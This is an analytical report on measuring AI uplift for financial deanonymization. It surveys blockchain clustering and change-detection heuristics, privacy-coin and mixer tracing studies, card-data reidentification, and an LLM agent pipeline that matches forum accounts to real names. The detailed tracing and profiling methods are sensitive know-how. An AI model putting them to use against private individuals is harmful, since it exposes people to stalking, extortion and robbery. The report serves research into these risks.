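# Measuring how much frontier AI models help people identify the owners of financial activity

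## Financial records, anonymity and the idea of uplift

Financial deanonymization means linking a payment, account or blockchain address to the person or organisation behind it. Police do it to catch thieves, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges do it to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Stalkers and extortionists also have reasons to try it. It has generally required training, paid software or legal powers, often in combination. Frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, can now search the web, query databases and reason about the results over many steps. Researchers call a model working in this way an agent. This report examines how much access to such a model helps someone who has none of the training, software or legal powers.

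### Two kinds of record

A bank record names the account holder, but only the bank can see all of it. Each party to a payment sees its own side, and outsiders see nothing. A public blockchain, by contrast, is a shared ledger, copied across many computers, on which anyone can read every transfer. The ledger identifies senders and recipients by address, a string of letters and numbers, instead of by name.

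*Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper, proposed the first currency of this kind. All transactions had to be public to prevent anyone from spending the same coin twice, so privacy had to come from keeping the owners unknown. Nakamoto compared this to a stock exchange's tape, which shows the time and size of each trade without the traders' names. Nakamoto also acknowledged that if somebody learns who owns one key, links between transactions may expose the owner's other payments.

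Linking a name to a cryptocurrency address exposes all of that address's past and future transactions, whereas a leaked bank statement exposes only the payments listed on it. The First Circuit accepted this point in *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), a US appeal over tax investigators' access to a cryptocurrency exchange's files. It still treated the exchange's records like bank records, in which American customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy against the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Farrell, 2025, *Justices Let Stand IRS' Summons For Coinbase User's Info*).

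### One invented payment

An imaginary customer, Dana, buys half a bitcoin from an exchange that has checked her passport. She withdraws it to address A, in a wallet on her laptop. A week later she pays a therapist 0.02 bitcoin at address B. Bitcoin payments usually return change to the sender, so the remaining 0.48, less a small fee, goes to a new address, C, also on Dana's laptop.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they lack |
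|---|---|---|
| The exchange | Dana's name, her passport, her purchase, the withdrawal to A | Proof that A is Dana's own and not a friend's |
| Anyone online | Every transfer through A, B and C, with amounts and times | Any name |
| The therapist | Dana's name, address A, and on the ledger how much A held | Dana's account at the exchange |
| A tracing company | The public transfers, plus a label marking the first sender as the exchange | Usually Dana's name, which sits in the exchange's files |
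| The police | The public transfers, the company's labels if they pay for them, the exchange's files if they compel it | Anything nobody recorded |

The therapist is the easiest party to overlook. Dana told the therapist her name for an ordinary reason, and the therapist can now look up, without tracing software, how much money she had and where it came from.

Company records also stop when Dana withdraws her coins to her laptop. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) defines an unhosted wallet as one that no outside company hosts or manages and whose user alone controls the access keys. If Dana had sent her coins to a second exchange, a standard known as the Travel Rule would have required the first exchange to pass on the names of the sender and recipient.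 A transfer to an unhosted wallet has no second company to receive those names. In its July update on virtual assets, FATF (2026) reported that 83% of the jurisdictions answering its survey had passed Travel Rule laws, but almost half of that group had yet to take any supervisory or enforcement action under them.

The Fifth Circuit case *United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020) shows how the police column works in practice. Federal agents investigating a child-abuse website that took payment in bitcoin hired an outside service, which analysed the public ledger and found the group of addresses that the website controlled. The agents then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information on every customer who had sent money to any of those addresses. They got Gratkowski's name from Coinbase's records, after using the ledger analysis to work out which company to ask and what to ask for.

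Legal powers of this kind can reach many people at once. The summons in the First Circuit case covered 14,355 accounts, and the court that enforced it ordered the exchange to hand over names, birth dates, taxpayer numbers and transaction logs. The First Circuit thought such records were reasonably likely to reveal customers' blockchain addresses too, directly or through analysis of the transactions.

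### Following, clustering and naming

People speak of "tracing" as though it were one activity. It covers at least three, with different products.

Following funds means going from transfer to transfer to see where money came from or went. This takes a minute with Dana's coins, but it can take weeks after a large theft, because the thief swaps one asset for another, splits the proceeds and runs them through accounts that also hold unrelated money. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as still largely manual and dependent on expert judgment. It tests AI agents on 24 real incidents, the smallest with 32 recorded transfers and the largest with 2.62 million. In one incident, only 0.7% of the transfers were related to the laundering. The agent starts from a few known transfers, queries the records, and submits the set it believes belongs to the case. On average, about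 81% of the transfers submitted by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in an agent that the researchers built, were correct. That is a strong result on a hard task, but the agent's output only links addresses and doesn't name their owners.

Clustering means grouping addresses that appear to have the same owner. In the example, an analyst would judge that A and C, which are both Dana's, share an owner and that B belongs to somebody else. Analysts use rules about how wallets tend to behave, and some rules are much more reliable than others. The result is a group of addresses whose owner is still unnamed.

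Attribution attaches a real-world name to an address or a cluster. The name has to come from outside the ledger, for example from an exchange's customer file or an off-chain cue. An off-chain cue is any outside information, such as a public post or a leaked record, that someone can match to a transaction. Mistakes at this step do the most damage. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that a false or deliberately planted label can tie an unrelated person to a whole cluster, and that innocent people can be suspected or even convicted as a result.

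An investigator can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. They may follow payments perfectly and still end at an address whose owner nobody can name. A thief who steals the therapist's client list learns Dana's name without following anything. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) define deanonymization broadly enough to include finding the internet address from which a payment came. They list three sources for it: dealings with third-party services, patterns on the ledger, and network traffic. They note that most public research on AI methods concerns the last two. In the Fifth Circuit case, however, a third-party service supplied the name.

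Most professionals who do this work rely on commercial tracing software that joins blockchain data to a private database of named addresses. In *Blockchain forensics*, the vendor TRM Labs lists its users as police, exchanges, banks and regulators, and describes officers looking up addresses on a phone and passing anything difficult to a specialist. However, *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) reports that the feature that ties addresses to case files is typically open only to a few licence holders within an organisation. Outside institutions, some journalists and independent investigators trace stolen funds and publish what they find. Criminals can use the same skills to identify people with large balances and rob or extort them.

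The direction of the search also varies. *When the cookie meets the blockchain* (2017) points out that police sometimes start with a suspicious transaction and look for the person behind it, and sometimes start with a person and look for their transactions. A stalker usually starts with a person and looks for their transactions.

Following funds requires understanding how assets move within and between blockchains, and judging which branch to pursue. FATF wants police and supervisors to have this kind of expertise. JD Supra's *FATF Targeted Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets* lists smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), transfers across chains, and analytics tools among the areas they should understand. Software does most of the clustering, so investigators mainly need to know when to distrust it. Attribution is closer to detective work, but much of it depends on access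 to information, for example through a subpoena, rather than on skill.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI model than with only the tools they would otherwise have. Those tools and the person's existing knowledge are the baseline.

The measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. If novices with a web browser can name the owners of 2 out of 20 addresses, and novices who also have a model can name the owners of 9, the uplift is 7 addresses. Some free websites already label addresses. If both groups can also use one of these websites, and the group without the model reaches 8 while the group with it still reaches only 9, the uplift falls to 1.

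A model's score when it works alone does not measure uplift. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested models on forum accounts, with no payments involved. In one experiment, their system matched 45.1% of accounts to the right professional profile at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, while an older matching method matched 0.1% at the same setting. This compares two pieces of software and does not show how an untrained person with a search engine would have done.

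When people claim that AI lowers the skill needed for tracing, they may mean any of four things.

They may mean that a model can find an owner whom the best human analyst could not have found from the same material. Lermen and colleagues do not base their argument on this. They write that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their models used.

The claim may instead be about who can identify the owner of financial activity. With a model's help, Dana's former partner, who has never read a ledger, might be able to do what previously took an analyst. This meaning is the closest to the everyday sense of "skill" and the one that an uplift study with novices addresses most directly.

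Speed is a separate kind of uplift. An analyst might use a model to finish an afternoon's work in ten minutes, but would have reached the same answer without it.

The last meaning of uplift concerns the number of targets. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent investigated. Someone who can investigate only one target a day has to choose, and usually has a reason for the choice. At a few dollars each, a person could investigate thousands of targets without any particular reason to suspect them. The number of targets can increase in this way even if the success rate for each one does not.

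Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a time trial with professional analysts measures speed but doesn't show whether Dana's former partner could make any progress.

### Scoring an identification

Suppose that Dana and nine other volunteers each give an evaluator one address they own. The evaluator's record of who owns which address is the ground truth, the independently known correct answers used to score identifications. A tester receives the ten addresses and a list of 200 people that includes the ten owners. She names an owner for five addresses, gets four right, and leaves the other five blank.

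Her precision, the share of her identifications that are correct, is four out of five, or 80%. Her recall, the share of the identifiable targets that she correctly identified, is four out of ten, or 40%. If she had guessed at all ten and got five right, her recall would have risen to 50%, but her precision would have fallen to 50%, with five addresses attributed to the wrong people. For this reason, a tester, human or machine, should be free to give no answer. The number of targets also matters, because at 90% precision, ten thousand identifications include a thousand false ones.

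The anonymity set is the group of candidates who remain possible once the tester has applied the available evidence. For Dana's address, it starts with 200 candidates. Evidence that the owner used a particular exchange might cut it to 40, and a cue about the date of a payment might cut it to 2. The tester still has not identified Dana, and a careful one would leave the answer blank and score nothing. But a robber with two names might visit both houses, so a test that counts only final answers can miss some of the harm. Lermen and colleagues add that outside a test, the right person may not be among the candidates at all.

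The 81% precision that Fu and colleagues report is for transfers, so it cannot be compared with a precision figure for names.

People now hold three competing views about what AI models change. The first is that models make it easy for anyone to expose the owners of financial activity, because the clues were often already public and people were protected by the labour needed to combine them. The second is that data and specialist tools limit what models can do, because reasoning cannot give a model access to a customer file or private database that its user cannot open. The third is that investigators should have the strongest tools, because criminals move stolen funds quickly and the authorities need to be able to trace, freeze and seize them just as fast, as FATF urges.

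## Published tracing methods and their measured accuracy

Software was linking addresses long before language models could, so measuring what models add requires knowing what the older methods can do. Nearly all of these methods take a habit that most users share and treat it as evidence that two addresses, or two payments, have the same owner. They make errors when a user doesn't have the habit. The error rate is hard to measure because people who know who owns an address rarely publish it, so researchers have relied on leaks, seized servers and information in the ledger itself.

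### Addresses that pay together

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, called its inputs, and the payer has to sign for each one with that address's secret key. Analysts therefore assume that all the inputs have one owner. This assumption is the shared-input rule, which the research literature calls the multi-input or co-spend heuristic.

Suppose Dana's remaining 0.48 bitcoin is at address C and a birthday present of 0.1 bitcoin is at address D. If she buys something for 0.5 bitcoin, her wallet has to draw on both, and anyone reading the ledger can put C and D in the same cluster. If she never spends them together, the rule can't link the two addresses.

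The shared-input rule is known to fail on CoinJoin payments, which several people build together, each signing only for their own input. The rule wrongly groups these people as one owner, so *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) advises against applying it to such payments. In *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool*, Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026) count more than 391,000 bitcoins mixed since 2018 through services that coordinate CoinJoins. Police action in June 2024 led the three leading coordinators to shut down.

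For years, the main evidence on the rule's accuracy came from a flaw in a lightweight wallet program. Jonas Nick exploited it in a 2015 thesis to recover the addresses in 37,585 users' wallets, and the rule linked more than 69% of those addresses. That figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many of other people's addresses the rule wrongly includes. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, attributed the rule's success mainly to people reusing addresses and merging coins when they didn't need to.

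Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, measured the heuristic's precision and recall using addresses that European cryptocurrency companies are legally required to report as their own. Among the reported addresses alone, the heuristic never merged two companies and recovered 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company, but one large company accounts for most of that success. When the researchers scored whole clusters, including the unreported addresses that the heuristic had added, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. For some companies the heuristic failed almost completely.

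The 0.36 may be somewhat too low, because if a company left some of its own addresses out of its report, the rule's score could drop for correctly finding them. Still, treating a raw cluster as a list of one owner's addresses is much riskier than the 69% figure suggests.

### Guessing which output is the change

Dana's payment to her therapist has two outputs, the therapist's at B and Dana's change at C, but the ledger doesn't show which is the change. An analyst who can identify the change can add C to Dana's cluster and trace her next payment.

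In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) proposed a rule for identifying which output of a transaction is change. Wallet software usually creates a new address for change, whereas people who receive payments often reuse an address. So if exactly one output goes to an address that has never appeared before, that output is probably the change. The researchers learned some Bitcoin businesses' addresses by dealing with them directly, then used clustering to extend those few names to what they call "a significant and active slice of the Bitcoin economy".

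The assumption is less reliable than it used to be. If the therapist also creates a fresh address for every client, the rule doesn't identify which address in the payment is Dana's. If Dana's wallet sends change back to an old address and the therapist's address is new, the rule can wrongly assign the therapist's address to Dana. This is worse than no answer because it treats the payer and the person she paid as one owner. A single such error between two exchanges merges all the customers of both into one "owner", which researchers call cluster collapse.

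Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how well the change output of a Bitcoin payment can be identified. They used 35.26 million payments whose change was already known because the sender later spent it together with coins from an address they had used before. They then compared 26 clues to which output is the change. Most clues were rarely wrong but applied to only a minority of payments, and their usefulness varied as wallet software changed. A simple vote among the clues found about 39% of the change outputs while wrongly flagging 0.06% of the others. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, found 82% at the same error rate.

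Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes across the whole ledger. Möser and Narayanan set an even stricter threshold, with an error rate of 0.044%, and ran the model on about 300 million payments whose change was unknown. If that error rate held outside the test set, it would mean roughly 130,000 mistaken mergers. The resulting clusters included one of 223.9 million addresses, which contained 113 of the 273 services whose names the researchers knew. They reduced the mistaken mergers between named services to seven by preventing the software from joining two clusters when the model was confident that one had paid the other. When they loosened the model to a 1% error rate, that number rose to 60, even with the constraint. The 2013 rule, which its inventors had said needed manual supervision, put 177 of the 273 services into one cluster when run without it.

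Möser and Narayanan acknowledge a circularity in this work. Their known answers come from the shared-input rule and so contain some of its errors. Their data also leave out many of the people who are careful never to reuse an address, who are presumably harder to trace.

In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) built a profile of how a known cluster usually behaves, which depends largely on its wallet software. They then looked for the output whose later spending fits the profile, rather than judging each payment by itself. This lets an analyst follow a "peel chain", a run of payments in which one owner gradually spends down a large sum and the change carries over from each payment to the next. They tested the method on 60 clusters that Chainalysis, a large tracing company, had confirmed as belonging to single services. Only 0.02% of the payments the method added to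 those clusters were wrong, compared with 12.7% to 64.19% for four older change rules.

The 0.02% figure comes from generous counting. Kappos and colleagues counted an addition as wrong only if Chainalysis had labelled the payment as somebody else's, and counted everything without a label as right. The figure was 0.62% before they improved the method by inspecting its mistakes on these same clusters. All the clusters belonged to services, whose automated payments are unusually regular, and none to individuals. The older rules did far worse under the same generous counting, so the improvement looks real, though its exact size is doubtful. The researchers warn investigators not to treat the output as definitive evidence, since a determined user could vary the habits the method depends on.

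*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that uses the structure of the whole payment network to learn which merges look suspicious. Allen and colleagues observe that such machine learning works best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Change detection has tens of millions of examples to learn from, but no comparable dataset exists for naming private individuals.

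### Ethereum

None of these methods applies directly to Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, because an Ethereum address works like a bank account. It holds a balance, and each ordinary payment leaves from one address and returns no change to the sender. Analysts therefore have to look for other patterns in how people use their addresses.

*Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (Friedhelm Victor, 2020) tested three rules for grouping addresses that belong to the same owner. The rule that grouped the most addresses relies on the personal deposit address that exchanges typically give each customer. If several addresses send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to that customer. The other two rules cover people who collect the same token giveaway through many addresses, and people who authorise one of their addresses to spend from another. Together the three rules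 clustered 17.9% of the active addresses that people control directly, and suggested that more than 340,000 owners had several addresses each.

The deposit rule fails when someone else pays into the account. If Dana's brother repays a loan by sending money straight to her deposit address, the rule treats his address as hers. Victor's 17.9% figure measures how often the rules apply, not how often they are right. Ethereum users have less reason than Bitcoin users to spread their money across many addresses, so an analyst may see most of a person's activity at one address without any clustering.

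### Systems built to hide the trail

Some systems are designed to break the links between payments. Studies of these systems have mostly found that the cryptography works, but that users reveal themselves through their own behavior.

Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, hides each coin being spent among decoys taken from earlier payments. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska et al., 2018) found that an observer could rule out every decoy for 62% of the spent coins that had any. This was possible because many early payments used no decoys, which revealed the coins they spent, and those coins could then be ruled out wherever they appeared as decoys in other payments. Even without this elimination, guessing that the newest coin was the real one would have been right about 80% of the time.

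Monero's developers made decoys compulsory in 2016, and later raised the number to 15 and changed how wallets choose them. The 62% figure therefore applies to old payments and is a poor guide to new ones. The upgrades did not alter payments already on the public ledger, so a Monero payment that was traceable in 2015 is still traceable.

Zcash has a public side and a "shielded" pool, where cryptographic proofs hide the sender, recipient and amount. *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (Kappos et al., 2018) examined money entering and leaving the pool. Most of it belonged to the currency's founders and to miners, who earn new coins by running the network, and both groups moved money in predictable ways. By setting aside the withdrawals they could explain, the researchers shrank the pool's anonymity set by 69.1%. Zcash responded with new privacy advice for users, and an upgrade later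 that year opened a new pool in which private payments took much less computation. The 69.1% figure applies only to the old pool, which few kinds of people used.

Mixers offer something similar on public blockchains. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw to a new address, so in principle any earlier depositor could be the person withdrawing. Wang et al. (2022) studied Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer on Ethereum, and found that clues on the ledger reduced the anonymity set (the group of possible depositors) by 27.34% on average. At that rate, a withdrawal with 1,000 possible depositors would still have about 727. The average reduction was 46.02% on a similar mixer on another blockchain.

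Wang et al. also found that a pool can provide less privacy even as it gains users. Tornado Cash began paying rewards to people who used the pool, which attracted users who wanted the rewards and took little care over privacy. With those users excluded, an observer's advantage in linking a withdrawal to the right depositor rose from 7.00% before the scheme to 13.50% after it. The user base has changed again since then. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025. *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, shows that deposits continued to exceed withdrawals after the sanctions.

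The newest measurements are of Railgun, a more flexible Ethereum pool whose users can deposit any amount and pay each other without withdrawing. In *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a deposit and a withdrawal belong to the same person, such as their timing, reused addresses and distinctive amounts. Rules based on these signs linked 17.65% of withdrawals to a single deposit.

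For the rest, they measured uncertainty in bits as A = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that deposit i was the source of the withdrawal. If N deposits are all equally likely, A is log₂ N, and each bit lost halves the number of candidates. A method that looks for groups of amounts with matching totals removed 3.42 bits from the median withdrawal, which is equivalent to dividing the number of candidates by about 11.

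How much this loss matters depends on the size of the pool. With 100,000 possible deposits, losing 3.42 bits still leaves the equivalent of more than 9,000, too many to identify an owner. The 17.65% are much more exposed if the links are correct, but nobody has confirmed the links, and Huseynov and colleagues present them as estimates. The links also only connect addresses to other addresses. However, these results come from ledger data alone, because the researchers deliberately left out social media and other outside sources that an actual stalker or investigator would use.

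### Listening to the network

Another family of methods uses the way news of a payment spreads from computer to computer, rather than the ledger. These methods rely on a computer passing on its own payments in a slightly different pattern from other people's. *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.74 on the live Bitcoin network. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. Adding clustering results improved performance by 20% to 40%. Biryukov and Tikhomirov tested a timing method on their own Bitcoin and Zcash payments and report high accuracy.

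These methods produce an IP address, which usually only the internet provider can link to a customer's name. The address may not be the payer's, because most ordinary wallets rely on someone else's computer to announce payments to the network. The methods also require specialist skills and equipment that monitors a chosen computer while it makes payments, so they are of little use for tracing past payments.

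### A commercial tool checked against seized records

Professionals mostly look addresses up in a specialist tracing tool instead of applying these rules by hand. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the market leader, Chainalysis, against unusually good ground truth, records from three criminal services that police had seized. The services were BestMixer, a company-run mixer, and Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, two marketplaces for drugs and other illegal goods.

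The researchers began by interviewing front-line investigators about how they use such tools, and designed the comparison to match. They checked which of each service's addresses Chainalysis had attributed to it, whether the flows of money in and out looked the same in the tool as in the records, and what role the found and missed addresses had played in the service. They describe the tool's attributions as a reliable lower bound, between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate depending on the service, with false positives below 0.5%. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the breakdown:

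| Seized service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis had identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

BestMixer had the lowest coverage and also the fewest false positives. A single accuracy score would hide this. It could also be badly misleading, because almost every address on a blockchain belongs to somebody other than the service being traced. If a service owns 1,000 addresses out of a million, a tool that never identifies any of them would still be 99.9% accurate, because it would be right about the other 999,000.

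False positives harm innocent people whose addresses the tool labels as BestMixer's, while poor coverage harms a bank that relies on the tool to keep BestMixer's money out, since three quarters of the mixer's addresses would have looked clean. On these figures, an investigator can put a good deal of trust in a label but can conclude almost nothing when an address has no label.

Lubbertsen and colleagues found that coverage changed over time, so the result depends on the date of the search. Coverage also depended heavily on whether the company had attributed certain key addresses, which suggests that a single good or bad attribution can change the total substantially. After bringing in a second tracing company, the researchers concluded that it was difficult to generalise from the results.

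*Hazy Transparency* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that tracing companies had known about all three services for years and could have built their methods around them. The article, which the exchange MEXC republished, comes from contributors to a court brief that disputes the reliability of Chainalysis's tools. The objection is fair. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) note that cryptocurrency analysis played a key role in the seizure of Wall Street Market, the service where Chainalysis had its best coverage. Coverage of a new service that nobody has investigated might well be closer to that of BestMixer, or worse.

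The critics' own experiment is less persuasive. They rewrote the records of ten Tornado Cash pools as if they were CoinJoin payments, applied the shared-input rule, and got false-positive rates of at least 7%. They acknowledge knowing in advance that the rule's assumption was false for these payments. The experiment confirms that the rule fails on CoinJoin payments, which its supporters already accept, but it cannot measure how often investigators will encounter such payments without recognising them.

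Chainalysis had few false positives, whereas Müller and colleagues found a precision of 0.36 for the most widely used clustering rule. The results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different services and different measures, but checking may also explain some of the difference. Müller and colleagues tested the rule with nobody checking its output, while Chainalysis does check, at least some of the time. Its staff had verified by hand the addresses in the confirmed clusters it gave to Kappos and colleagues, usually by asking the service. This checking is presumably much of what customers pay for.

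### Card payments

Clustering is unnecessary for card payments because the bank already knows which purchases belong to which card. The worry is that cardholders could still be identified when a bank removes their names and shares the rest of the data, for instance with researchers or advertisers.

*Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people. The records had no names or account numbers, only the shop, day and price of each purchase. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. Adding the prices raised the risk of reidentification by 22% on average. Making the data coarser, by grouping shops into areas or days into longer periods, gave only limited protection.

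A colleague might know where Dana bought lunch on Monday, shoes on Wednesday, petrol on Friday and a book on Saturday. Thousands of people visited each of those places, but hardly anyone else visited all four on those days, so these few purchases are enough to single out Dana's card. If the colleague also has three months of card records with the names removed, he can find the one card that matches and read the rest of Dana's spending.

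The 90% figure applies only to someone who already has the card records. De Montjoye and colleagues measured how many people were unique in the data and did not identify anyone. Someone who tried would need to know four of the target's purchases without error and be sure that the target's card was in the data set. If the data cover only some of a country's cardholders, the one card that fits may belong to a stranger.

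Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016) raised a different objection in a comment in *Science*, arguing that the study had tested data with hardly any protection and that established techniques could have anonymised the records properly. One technique alters the data until each person is indistinguishable from several others. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that the critics had succeeded only on an artificial data set, and that such techniques fail on real records of people's movements and spending, which are far more complex. The dispute is about how much detail a data set can lose and still be useful. Neither side denied that detailed records with only the names removed are easy to search for a person the searcher already knows something about.

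### What a test can take from these methods

Much of this work is mechanical, because once an analyst has chosen the rules, software applies them to millions of payments and produces the same result for everyone. Some of the tools are free. Möser and Narayanan built their study on an open-source program and published their data, and Huseynov and colleagues released their code. If participants in a test get credit for clustering addresses, the test will largely measure whether they had the right program. An AI model that finds and runs such a program for a novice may still be helping, but only by giving them access to software.

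Tracing requires judgement when the rules give no answer, or give one that might be wrong. Kappos and colleagues describe a case in which US investigators had linked a withdrawal from an exchange to a deposit at a mixer. Working forwards from the exchange, the method stopped after one step because it could not tell the two outputs apart. Working backwards from the mixer, it reached the exchange after seven steps. But the method could not distinguish between payments from that period, so it could have continued backwards indefinitely without detecting a change of owner. The researchers trusted the link only because several separate paths led back to the same withdrawal. A novice with the same software would have received the same output, but might have believed it for a worse reason, or believed a false link just as readily. Test items like this would show whether a model supplies any judgement,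 provided some of them have no good answer.

The last step, naming the owner, usually depends on private data. Kappos and colleagues also looked at 197 addresses to which ransomware victims had made payments. Twenty of them fell into clusters averaging 2.9 million addresses each, which belonged to exchanges, mixers and similar services. For those twenty, clustering identified only a company with many customers. This is why *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* calls a link to an exchange arguably the most important thing that police can learn from the ledger. People without police powers to obtain customer records need other sources. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *Evaluating usage of the Whirlpool Bitcoin privacy protocol* lists open sources, court disclosures, data leaks and privately shared data among those that analysts combine with the ledger.

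None of these studies measured how accurately a stranger can identify a private person with a handful of addresses, such as Dana, so an evaluator can't take an expected success rate from them. Lubbertsen, Müller and Kappos and their colleagues all scored the tracing of services, which have thousands of addresses and regular transaction patterns. Nick studied ordinary users' wallets, but tested whether a rule could link their addresses, not whether anyone could identify the owners.

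## The case that AI models make exposure cheap for anyone

Dana's payment to her therapist has been public since she made it, and the facts that would connect it to her may be public too. People who think AI makes exposure easy believe she was protected mainly because nobody thought putting those facts together was worth a day's work. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that models remove it by doing the work for a few dollars. A model can do this without outperforming a skilled investigator, as long as it is cheap enough to make ordinary people worth targeting.

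Suppose someone would gain a sum V from learning who owns an account, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. An attempt is worth making if pV > c, or equivalently if V is more than c/p. That threshold is $600 for an investigator who charges $300 and succeeds half the time, and $8 for a model that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds equally often. Few strangers would gain $600 from identifying Dana, but a scammer might easily gain $8. Scruples and some fear of the law also restrain most people, and a cheaper search doesn't remove those restraints.

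Daniel Paleka, who worked on the study with Lermen, says in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that security is "now broken" for anyone who has relied on "no one ever spend[ing] hours or days investigating who you are". He expects insurers and background-check companies to take a keen interest.

The "hours" in this comparison are an estimate, because Lermen and colleagues did not time any human investigators. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, a December 2026 paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the evaluator METR, reports actual prices. In one test, an agent costing $16 matched what private investigators found for nearly $300. A Chinese technology article, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes the paper's results.

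The researchers also had an agent compile longer profiles of about 140 consenting volunteers, at about $100 each. Of the 89 who read theirs in full, 80% found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. On average, they rated the profiles 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. One volunteer wrote that the agent had exposed a well-hidden affair by working out that two relationships overlapped. The study did not try to identify the owners of wallets, but it is good evidence that investigating someone has become much cheaper.

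### From an online account to a name

By February 2026, Lermen and colleagues had run two main experiments whose results are easy to confuse. In one, an agent with web search received a summary of a person's writing on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and tried to name the writer. All 338 targets had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers before the test.

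The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its recall was 67% at 90% precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice at 90% precision. The researchers suggest the career posts were harder because many discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project.

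The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. They judged that it had identified nine of the scientists, but they had no answer key to confirm this.

These tests can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. For their other main experiment, Lermen and colleagues therefore built a system with four stages they could switch on one at a time. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker would also start with a known person and look for their unknown account.

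In the first stage, extraction, a model condenses each person's posts into a short description of their work, background and interests. The search stage converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and retrieves the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to the target's. In the reasoning stage, one model picks the most likely match or rejects all 100, and a stronger model checks the choice. The calibration stage gives each match a confidence score, so the system can withhold matches that score below a chosen level. Each stage resembles ordinary summarising or searching, which is one reason the researchers doubt that AI companies could block such use.

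| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method is based on a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. It compares people on a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. It does badly here partly because forum posts seldom contain details that fit the list.

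The search-only row already includes a good deal of AI, because one model wrote the descriptions and another converted them into numbers. The increase from 4.4% to 45.1% therefore isolates what a model adds by comparing candidates and judging its own confidence. This reasoning matters much more when errors have to be rare, roughly doubling recall at 90% precision but multiplying it by ten at 99%. Search can often find the right person but can't reliably tell them from somebody similar. Reasoning mostly helps by rejecting the lookalikes, which a person would otherwise have to do by hand. That supports the argument from cost, because a system isn't cheap if someone has to be paid to check every answer.

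The models may have been trained on some of these posts and memorized who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that results improved with more reasoning effort, which memorization alone would not explain.

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it dropped from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and the researchers project about 45% with a million.

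However, every LinkedIn profile in that test had a matching account. Someone searching through strangers would mostly encounter people who have no match, and could falsely match any of them. Using a separate set of Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system would still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

This estimate is fragile because reaching that precision requires the system to wrongly match only about one in a million accounts that have no true match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. A test of that size could easily miss an error rate of one in 5,000, which would reduce precision to about 4%. There is much better evidence that anyone can cheaply pursue one chosen person than that anyone can cheaply expose a whole population.

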